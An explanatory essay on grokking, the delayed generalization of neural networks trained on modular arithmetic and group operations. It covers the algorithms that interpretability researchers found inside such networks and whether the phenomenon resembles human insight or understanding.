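# Grokking as a candidate for machine insight and understanding

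## The grokking experiment and the two questions it raises

Grokking is a pattern of delayed learning in neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means giving the network examples and adjusting the weights slightly at each step to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. In grokking, the network soon gets nearly all its training examples right but keeps failing on examples of the same kind that weren't used in training, and it appears to have stopped improving. After much more training, with no new examples and no change in the task, it starts to get the unseen examples right too. In the clearest cases, it eventually gets nearly all of them right.

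Power, Burda and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of the pattern in *Grokking* (2022). The team, mostly at OpenAI, had already used the name in a 2021 workshop version of the paper. Writers have since described the late improvement in terms usually applied to people, saying that the network has an "aha moment" or that it stops memorizing and starts to understand. These descriptions raise two questions: whether the change happens the way human insight does, and whether the resulting network understands anything.

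### Filling in the blanks of a table

Power and colleagues took their tasks from binary operations, rules that take two items and return a third. A simple example is modular addition, which is addition that wraps round at a fixed number *p*, as hours do on a clock. With *p* = 5, adding 3 and 4 gives 2, because 7 is 2 more than 5. The whole operation fits in a table with a row for the first number and a column for the second. Here it is for *p* = 5, with eight of the 25 cells left blank:

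| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

The seventeen filled cells play the part of the training set, the examples from which a network learns. The blank cells are the test set, held-out examples that serve only to check it. (Power and colleagues call this the validation set.)

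A reader can fill the blanks in a few seconds by using what they already know about numbers. The network starts without that knowledge. It receives each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure and can learn only from how the symbols combine, so a fairer version of the puzzle would replace the five digits with five letters in scrambled order. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku. They also point out that some operations, such as addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero), have identical tables once one renames the symbols, so nothing in the network's input distinguishes them.

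One way to get the seventeen filled cells right is to use a lookup table, which stores each input with its answer and contains no rule. The table is useless on the other eight cells. Fitting the training examples in a way that doesn't help with unseen ones is called memorization. The other way is to compute the rule, which gives all 25 cells. Getting unseen examples right is called generalization. Both methods get a perfect training score, so we can't use that score to tell them apart.

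The test set can show whether a network has captured the rule that generated the table, and it does so unusually clearly when the table is finite. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the training and test cells belong to one table, and only chance decides which cell goes where. A network that fails on the test cells has therefore not captured the rule, because those cells don't pose an unfamiliar kind of problem. The same fact limits what passing means, since the test cells cover only the rest of that table.

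### A delay of nearly a million steps

The best-known run used division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, *x* divided by *y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, and a random half of them went into the training set. The network was a small transformer, the same design that underlies large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding those that encode the symbols. It received each equation as a short string of symbols, and only the answer counted towards the score. Random guessing would be right about once in 97 attempts.

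Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose above chance until about step 100,000, and took close to 1,000,000 steps to become nearly perfect. About 99.9% of the run therefore came after the network had almost fully learned the training set, as measured by accuracy.

Training minimizes the loss, a continuous measure of error that depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer, whereas accuracy depends only on whether that answer ranks first. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. So while test accuracy stayed low, the network was by this measure getting worse at the unseen problems. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) divides the usual course of events into a memorization phase, a plateau and a generalization phase, and describes the plateau as stagnation in both accuracy and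 loss, but in the division run only accuracy stagnated.

The delay in this run may not be typical, because Power and colleagues chose its settings to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They trained for a million steps, compared with 100,000 in most of their runs, and left out weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights towards zero during training and which they found especially good at improving generalization. The delay is much less extreme in Bertolotti and Cazzola's example of grokking, where training loss nears zero within 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and test accuracy climbs between epochs 4,000 and 8,000.

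The wait is also longer when the network trains on less of the table. Power and colleagues measured this on a different operation, combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the table has 14,400 cells. When the training set held between 25 and 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, five such cuts multiply the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell as the set shrank. Final test accuracy still reached 100% throughout that range.

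When the training set contains a large share of the table, however, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together, with little delay. Grokking in these experiments occurs when the training set is just larger than the minimum from which the network can generalize within its budget of steps. For some tables, the networks never generalized within that budget. On *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they did little more than memorize the training set, even when it contained 95% of the table.

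Used strictly, then, "grokking" means generalization to unseen examples that arrives long after the network has fitted its training examples. Zhao puts the condition in terms of two times. If training accuracy becomes nearly perfect at step $t_{\text{train}}$ and test accuracy at step $t_{\text{test}}$, a run exhibits grokking when

$$1 \ll t_{\text{train}} \ll t_{\text{test}},$$

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". He warns against using the word for every late improvement in a test score, and adds that the two times depend on where one sets the bar: moving it from 95% to 99% accuracy can change the delay one reports. Nothing in the condition requires the rise in test accuracy to be quick, either. In the division run the climb from the first clear signs to near-perfection occupied most of the million steps. On a logarithmic axis, which gives the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000 the same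 width as the step from 100 to 1,000, it looks far more abrupt than it does in a plain count of steps.

### A word that promises understanding

Although the strict sense of "grokking" implies nothing about real understanding, the word itself strongly suggests it. Robert Heinlein coined "grok" as a Martian verb in his novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Grok*, it literally means "to drink" and nearly always stands for a deep, intuitive or empathic understanding, in which "the observer becomes a part of the observed". Science-fiction fans took up the word, followed by the counterculture of the late 1960s. By the early 1980s it was also programmers' slang, and to grok a programming language meant to have made it part of oneself, beyond just being able to write in it.

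Power and colleagues do not explain why they chose the word "grokking", and they use it in two ways. Their abstract describes networks that learn by "grokking" a pattern, which sounds like a claim about what the network does with the pattern. In the body of the paper, the word is a label for a late rise in test accuracy. The story of the discovery has probably encouraged the first reading. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a researcher forgetting to stop a training run before leaving on holiday, and *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, says the network, left running by accident, "suddenly had a lightbulb moment".

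Textbooks now use similar language. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces grokking with the question of how models move from memorization to "true understanding", and says that when test accuracy rises sharply the model "seems to experience an 'aha moment'". A newer textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), takes grokking to suggest that longer training can bring "qualitative shifts from memorization to understanding". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) is a little more guarded. It presents the contrast between remembering and understanding as figurative, though a later passage, without that qualification, credits the model with an ability to "understand the general pattern".

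The "from … to" in these phrases may mislead, because a network can generalize while still memorizing. In one experiment, Power and colleagues replaced the answers of some training equations with wrong ones. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, wrong answers included, and with up to about 1,000 such exceptions they generalized almost as well as they did without them.

"Aha moment" also has an unrelated use in AI. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), researchers use the term when a language model trained with rewards for correct answers stops partway through a written solution, reflects in a human-sounding tone and corrects itself. This happens within a single answer, whereas a grokking network outputs only one symbol per problem and changes over thousands of training steps.

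### Insight, and the feeling of insight

Insight is a sudden change in how a person represents a problem, one that brings a solution or a better strategy. Suppose somebody cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. A solver may spend a long time trying placements. Then she may suddenly realise that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners were the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no placement can work. She has received no new information about the board, but she now treats the puzzle as a counting problem rather than an arrangement problem.

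The aha experience is the conscious feeling of suddenness and confidence that often accompanies an insight. People have also had this feeling about ideas that turned out to be wrong, and someone can come to see a problem differently without having it.

Grokking resembles insight in that a long period without visible progress ends in success, with no new information in between. But talk of a network's "aha moment" conflates insight with the feeling that accompanies it. A test accuracy curve might be indirect evidence that a network has come to represent its problem differently, but it is not evidence of a feeling. The comparison worth investigating is therefore with insight itself, and it depends on what happens inside the network during the plateau. If the network stays much the same and then reorganizes abruptly, the comparison has some merit. If the general solution develops steadily before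 test accuracy improves, only the test score changes suddenly.

The article with the lightbulb moment also quotes Richard Baraniuk, an engineer at Rice University, who compares grokking to the rule of thumb that expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice. This is nearly the opposite of insight. Even if someone who has practised the violin for 10,000 hours has had an insight about it, that is not why she plays well. Both comparisons fit the basic shape of the curve, a long wait followed by success, so we can't choose between them from the shape alone.

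### Why the answers can differ

Grokking raises the question of whether the process by which the network changes is like insight, and the separate question of whether the state it is in after training amounts to understanding modular arithmetic. The answer to either question could be yes while the answer to the other is no, although the phrase "aha moment of understanding" makes them sound like a single question.

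A pupil who gradually learns long division over a winter may end up able to do it, explain it and spot a classmate's mistake. She understands long division, though she never had a moment of insight. A network could likewise learn the general rule gradually and still have whatever understanding requires. The runs with a large training set support this. Their training and test accuracy rise nearly together, without the long delay seen in grokking, yet they also produce a network that fills in the whole table. If the grokked network understands the operation, it would be odd to deny that the other one does merely because it learned faster.

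Suppose someone plays a number game that requires a chain of small calculations to reach each answer. She suddenly notices that the last result in the chain always equals the second, and from then on she skips the remaining calculations. This counts as insight because the way she represents the task changes suddenly and gives her a better strategy. But she may not know why the shortcut works, and she will be lost if the game changes. Similarly, a network might switch abruptly to a better procedure and still lack something that understanding requires.

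The usual view is that understanding requires something beyond correct answers. A lookup table with all 9,312 cells of the division table would never make a mistake, but few people would say it understands division. The held-out cells show that the network is not just a lookup table, because it cannot have stored answers it never received. They do not show how it arrives at those answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* gives a related example in its discussion of how to grade a model's reasoning. Asked to solve 2*x* + 4 = 10, a model writes that *x* must be half of 10, which is 5, then that 5 − 2 = 3, and concludes that *x* = 3. The textbook calls the steps completely flawed and the correct answer an accident. The first step is false as written, but halving both sides of the equation gives *x* + 2 = 5, and so *x* = 5 − 2, which is a valid method. We cannot tell from the answer alone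 whether the model got it right by accident or followed a sound procedure and described it badly.

By examining the weights of small networks trained on modular addition, researchers have been able to identify the procedure the networks use. They turn numbers into angles and combine them. Philosophical accounts of understanding disagree about whether having such a procedure is enough, or whether one must also be able to explain it, apply it to new problems or know why it works.

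The distinction between process and state also affects which evidence is relevant. Comparing grokking with insight requires records from throughout training, but the finished network, or a copy of it, is enough to study whether it understands. If someone loaded the final weights of the division run onto another computer, the copy would fill in the table exactly as the original does, without having gone through a plateau or a jump. The copy understands division modulo 97 exactly as well, or as little, as the network that trained for a million steps, unless understanding depends on how it was acquired, which is a substantial claim that would have to be defended.

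## The algorithm a network learns for modular addition

In the best-understood case of grokking, the network learns to do modular addition with trigonometry. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it gets its answers. They used weight decay and trained the network on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon fitted the training set, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

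Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses a procedure they call Fourier multiplication. It turns numbers into angles, combines the angles with trigonometric identities, and turns the result back into a number.

### Addition as rotation

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because nine-twelfths of a turn plus five-twelfths is one full turn plus two-twelfths. The same method works for any modulus *p* if the circle has *p* positions. Sums of *p* or more need no separate subtraction, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

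The numbers can go round the circle in more than one order. At frequency 1 they are in their usual order, and at frequency 2 each number is at twice its usual angle, so consecutive numbers are two places apart. In general, frequency *k* puts the number *a* at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k$ = 2π*k*/*p*. The algorithm has three steps.

1. For a few frequencies *k*, represent *a* by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of its point on the circle, and do the same for *b*.
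2. With α standing for the first number's angle, $w_k a$, and β for the second's, $w_k b$, find the coordinates of the combined angle from the angle-addition identities:
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$
3. Give every candidate answer *c* a score that measures how close its point is to the combined angle, and add the scores over the frequencies:
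$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The candidate with the highest score is the answer.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 sits at 257° and has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), while 4 sits at 206° and has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 103°, which is where 2 sits. The scores for all seven candidates are:

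| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

This procedure still relies on some memorization, because its first step looks up each number's coordinates in a stored table. With five frequencies, that table holds ten coordinates for each of 113 numbers, or 1,130 values, compared with 12,769 answers in the full addition table. The network stores nothing about particular pairs and computes their sums from the coordinates.

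### Why one frequency is not enough

The right answer has the highest score in the table even with frequency 1 alone, and for a prime *p* this is true of any single frequency. But the margin is much smaller when *p* is large. The neighbours score 0.62 modulo 7 and cos(2π/113), or 0.998, modulo 113. A network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so only the differences between scores matter. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as its neighbour modulo 113, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 4,500, which would take very large weights, and weight decay discourages those.

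Adding a second frequency helps because it puts different numbers next to each other. In the example, frequency 1 gives 1 and 3 high scores because they are next to 2, but frequency 2 gives them −0.22. Frequency 2 puts 5 and 6 next to 2 instead, and frequency 1 gave those −0.90. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. Adding frequency 3 would bring the right answer's total to 3 and every wrong answer's total to −0.5.

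Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. Multiplying the scores by about 3 would then be enough to make the right answer a thousand times as probable as that wrong one.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound on how many are needed if they are picked at random. By their formula, six frequencies are enough modulo 113 to give a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Thirteen are enough for a modulus ten thousand times larger. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned also rose roughly with the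 logarithm of the modulus. A few networks succeeded with one frequency, but only at the edge of the range of training settings that worked.

### Evidence from inside the network

An algorithm can give the right answers without being the one a network uses, so Nanda and colleagues looked for signs of it at each stage of the computation. Each number enters the network as an embedding, a list of 128 values specific to that number. The attention mechanism combines information about *a* and *b*. Each of 512 neurons then takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. Finally, the output weights turn the neurons' activity into 113 scores, one for each candidate answer.

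They started with the embeddings, which had appreciable strength at only six frequencies. The small number matters because any list of 113 values is a sum of waves at up to 56 frequencies plus a constant. The later stages made significant use of only five of the six, and the attention and the neurons' activity also rose and fell periodically. This is good evidence that the network places numbers on circles, but it doesn't show what the network does next, because more than one procedure can start from the same circles.

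If the third step is right, the output weights should consist almost entirely of the waves $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ at the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the 113 × 512 matrix of these weights from those ten waves, and the part left over was less than 0.55% of the matrix in size. They also checked what the neurons feed into each wave. For the cosine at frequency 14, it was mainly 44.6 times the product of the two numbers' cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. The angle-addition identity requires the two multipliers to be equal, and they nearly are, so the result is close to 44.1 times the cosine of the combined angle. Across the ten waves, terms of this kind accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in what the neurons supplied. So the network does contain the cosine and sine of the combined angle where the algorithm needs them.

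Individual neurons fit less neatly. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines at one frequency and their products accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. The formula described the other 79 less well, and even a good fit can miss something that matters. To find out whether the unexplained activity affects the network's answers, one has to change the network and see what happens.

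Nanda and colleagues did this in several ways, measuring the effect on the loss, which started at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When they replaced the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. They also tested the ten directions in the neurons' activity that the output weights use. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Discarding only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

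These interventions show that the five frequencies cause the network's success, which curve-fitting alone could not establish. They also cover every possible input, since the whole table has only 12,769 cells. They don't explain how neurons that can only add and cut off negative values produce the products in the second step. The detailed analysis concerns a single network, although Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results for other depths, primes and amounts of training data.

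### The clock and the pizza

A different network can start from the same circles and follow another procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention and used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. In the second, they fixed the attention to always give both numbers equal weight. Ordinary attention can help with the multiplication in the clock's second step because it lets one input control how strongly another counts, while fixed attention can only add the inputs.

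The network with fixed attention averaged the two points on the circle. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle, at 231°. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 51°. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the line through these two midpoints, and every other answer has its own line. The area around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, so Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. To get the answer, the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

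It does so by doubling the angle. Twice 51° is 103° (allowing for rounding), and twice 231° is 463°, which is the same direction after a full turn. Doubling does not require the network to multiply its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly equal to cos 2*t*, and two neurons can together compute an absolute value. The resulting score at frequency *k* is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

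The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor makes the pizza less reliable on some pairs. At frequency 1, it is 0.90 for 5 and 4, so the pizza's score is close to the clock's. For 5 and 2, which lie nearly opposite each other, it is only 0.22, and the right answer scores just 0.08 higher than its neighbours. At frequency 2, the factor for 5 and 2 rises to 0.90. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, partly because each frequency is unreliable for some pairs.

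Zhong and colleagues compared the two formulas on the fixed-attention network, keeping one circle of its embeddings at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. On its own, the 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the clock. The network's mistakes also supported the pizza formula. With a single circle, it got 32.8% of the table right and failed at particular values of *a* − *b*, as expected from the pizza formula's extra factor. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary transformer reached 100%.

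Zhong and colleagues varied the attention gradually from fixed to ordinary to test what determines which algorithm a network learns. Most networks with circular embeddings switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some may have used a mixture of the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers met the paper's strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

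As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, their account of the pizza algorithm also didn't explain how the neurons double the angle. They confirmed that the neurons do this by listing the neurons' outputs for every possible input. The 2024 paper explains the doubling by treating the layer of neurons as a numerical approximation to an integral.

### The dispute over rearrangements

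Modular addition is one of many operations that form what mathematicians call groups. In a group, any two elements combine to give a third, one element leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such operations with the same algorithm. The network represents each element by a matrix and multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*. It then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of a candidate *c*, and scores the candidate by the trace of the product (the sum of its diagonal entries). For suitable matrices, the trace is largest when *c* is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so Fourier multiplication is a special case of this algorithm.

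Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea on the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, which Power and colleagues had used to measure how the delay depends on the amount of data. Two of the patterns predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores. When they kept only those two patterns, the test loss fell by 70%. They also reported finding the product of the matrices in the neurons' activity.

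In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of network but concluded that the neurons test simple facts about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves object 1 to place 5. They found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where the "matrix" is a single number.

A neuron can test whether object 1 ends up in place 5 after two rearrangements. If the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3, the second has to move whatever is in place 3 to place 5. The neuron receives one number that depends on where the first rearrangement sends object 1, and another that depends on which place the second rearrangement moves to place 5. Training has tuned these numbers to cancel when the two places match, so if the neuron is active, object 1 has not ended up in place 5. Twenty-five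 such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify the combined rearrangement. The rearrangements that pass a given test form a coset.

Both accounts explain the pattern in the scores. Stander and colleagues showed that the number of cosets that the true product shares with a candidate correlates with the trace, even if the network never computes a trace. To test their account, they altered 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%, as expected if the inputs have to cancel. They also replaced the neurons' usual response, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this.

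*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the two earlier papers had each described part of the same structure. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. The main example has five vectors, and each matrix permutes them just as the corresponding rearrangement permutes the five objects. A neuron whose weights come from such a set shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Both earlier papers described individual neurons correctly, but neither explained precisely how the neurons combine to give an answer.

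Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test of an explanation. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it gets at least a certain share of cases right, and do so faster than by trying every case. They trained 100 networks on the five-object task and wrote programs that used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. With the coset explanation, this minimum was 0% for every network. With their own explanation, it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the calculation took about a third of the time needed to check every case. It was still 0% for roughly half of the networks, which they say they do not fully understand.

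An explanation may be true even if it yields no guarantee, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Passing an intervention test is only weak evidence that an explanation is right. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. Similarly, in modular addition, removing frequencies showed that Nanda and colleagues' network depends on them, but a pizza network also depends on its frequencies, so this test does not show which of the two algorithms a network uses.

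### A common template and a theory of training

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, we can identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only 10 is in both groups.

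A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors except 1, so a network can't group numbers exactly by their remainders. In McCracken and colleagues' account, each neuron instead picks out an approximate group of numbers close to the right answer on the circle for that neuron's frequency. The groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66 evenly, which make the groups exact.

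The clock and the pizza still differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a standard search procedure that two programs can implement with different data structures. The networks do the same thing at the level of the template, but in the details the clock multiplies and the pizza averages. Which level matters depends on what one wants to know, and the choice affects whether we should credit all these networks with the same understanding, if any. The extension to other groups is a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues support it with the coset results on rearrangements, but they did not test the many groups between those and modular addition.

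In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain more fully how the neurons work together and how they acquire their frequencies. Their main network has 512 neurons and no attention, and it learned addition modulo 23. They usually trained it on the whole addition table, which makes the learning easier to analyse. After training, each neuron had a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies were present.

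One neuron alone gives a poor answer. Its contribution contains a wave that peaks at the right candidate, but also other waves that depend on the neuron's phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted along. Among the neurons with the same frequency, the phases spread evenly round the circle, so most of the unwanted waves cancel when the contributions add up. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting. For an idealized version, in which each neuron squares its input, they proved that the total score for a candidate *c* is proportional to

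$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,\big([c = 2a] + [c = 2b]\big),$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo *p* and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets 2.5. The candidates 3 and 1 get 0.75 each, because 5 + 5 is 3 and 4 + 4 is 1 in this arithmetic, and all the others get −1. The two false peaks come from a factor that depends on *a* − *b*, much like the pizza's. They never overtake the right answer.

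The idealized version also helps explain where the products come from. Squaring *u* + *v* gives *u*² + 2*uv* + *v*², which contains the product *uv* even though nothing multiplied *u* by *v* directly. Real neurons don't square their inputs, but their response bends at zero, which has a similar effect. He and colleagues replaced this response in a trained network with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With a linear response or a cube, whose output changes sign when the input does, accuracy dropped to about 4%, roughly the rate of random guessing. This makes the absolute-value test on rearrangements look less distinctive, since networks that do modular addition with waves also pass it.

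A neuron gets its frequency through a process that He and colleagues compare to a lottery. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and all of them grow at once during training. The frequency that starts out strong, with its input and output waves already well aligned, grows fastest and soon dwarfs the rest. This would explain why networks trained on the same task end up with different frequencies, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed with their matrices. The proof mainly covers neurons that square their inputs and networks with small starting weights.

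*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that He and colleagues describe the weights as sums of waves from the outset, and so assume that waves are relevant to modular addition. Waves can solve the task, but this does not explain why training should find them. The paper tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training examples, using a small network that learned modular addition from a dataset with some wrong answers mixed in.

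## Gradual changes inside the network before the test score jumps

After Nanda and colleagues worked out their network's algorithm, they measured how much of it the network already contained at earlier stages of the same training run. That amount grew for thousands of epochs while test accuracy was still low.

They tracked this growth with progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that change more smoothly than test accuracy. The idea came from earlier work on a different task, in which networks also seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeed.

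### Progress on a task with no partial credit

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities. Each example is a string of +1s and −1s, and the right answer is the product of the numbers in a few fixed positions. The network has to learn which positions matter. If three out of 50 do, there are 19,600 possibilities.

The task is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. A learner that has found two of the three positions but has the third one wrong will get half the answers right. The error therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly. Barak and colleagues considered two explanations. Training might be a random search that eventually finds the right positions, or it might make steady progress that doesn't affect the error until late.

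None of a million training runs finished almost at once, whereas some would have if training were a random search. The time a run took also depended mostly on its random starting weights, and much less on which examples it received. Beyond a certain width, widening the network brought little further speedup, although it should have sped up a random search by allowing more attempts in parallel.

The alternative is that training favours the right positions from the beginning. For example, when strings have five positions and two of them matter, a single neuron that gives all five equal weight and responds when the +1s outnumber the −1s can't compute the answer. But on average, the first training step raises its weights for the two positions that matter and lowers each of the other three by a third as much. With longer strings the difference is much smaller, so it takes many steps to add up.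 Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealized network, the error rate stays at 49% or higher for nearly all the time before the network succeeds.

One measure of progress was the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew during the plateau, and it behaved differently in networks trained on random answers. Most runs used new examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorize, but networks trained on a limited set of examples with weight decay grokked.

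### Restricted and excluded loss

Barak and colleagues derived their measure from a theory of how training works on parities. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a trained network, then measured how much an earlier version of it relied on the five frequencies that the finished one used.

To calculate restricted loss, the researchers broke the network's scores for all pairs of numbers into waves. They kept only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies, then measured the loss. While restricted loss is high, the network isn't yet using those frequencies in a way that produces right answers. When it falls, the part of the network that carries out the final algorithm is improving, even if other parts still make the network's answers wrong.

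For excluded loss, they instead removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five of them does little harm to a network that relies on memorization, and its excluded loss stays low. Once the network uses the algorithm for its training examples too, removing the key frequencies raises the loss much more. A rise in excluded loss is therefore a sign that the network is moving from memorization to the algorithm, which training accuracy can't show.

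### Three phases of one run

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the run on addition modulo 113 into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

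In the first phase, the network fits the training set without using the key frequencies. During the next 8,000 epochs, neither training loss nor test loss changes much, but the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the circuit that does Fourier multiplication. Test accuracy rises at around epoch 10,000, after the start of a cleanup phase in which the network removes its memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay. On their account, the network has already learned the algorithm by then, and the test score jumps because the memorized solution no longer interferes with the algorithm on unseen pairs.

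"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" says that the circuit forms "well before" grokking occurs, but its curves show a less clear separation. Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the point where test loss drops. The strength of the embeddings and output weights also became sharply more concentrated in a few frequencies during cleanup. By epoch 9,400 the algorithm was well developed but unfinished, and some of the internal change was nearly as abrupt as the jump in test score.

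### Gradual, early and recognizable

"Hidden progress" in a network can mean that its internals change gradually, that they change before the test score jumps, or that an observer could have recognized the change as progress at the time. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Gradual change is expected, because each training step changes the weights only slightly, and a quantity that depends smoothly on them must also change gradually. The more important question is whether the change is spread over the plateau or concentrated near its end. In the run on addition modulo 113, excluded loss rose and restricted loss fell over thousands of epochs, most of them before the jump. Nanda and colleagues report similar results for other models. These results are good evidence that the change was gradual and early.

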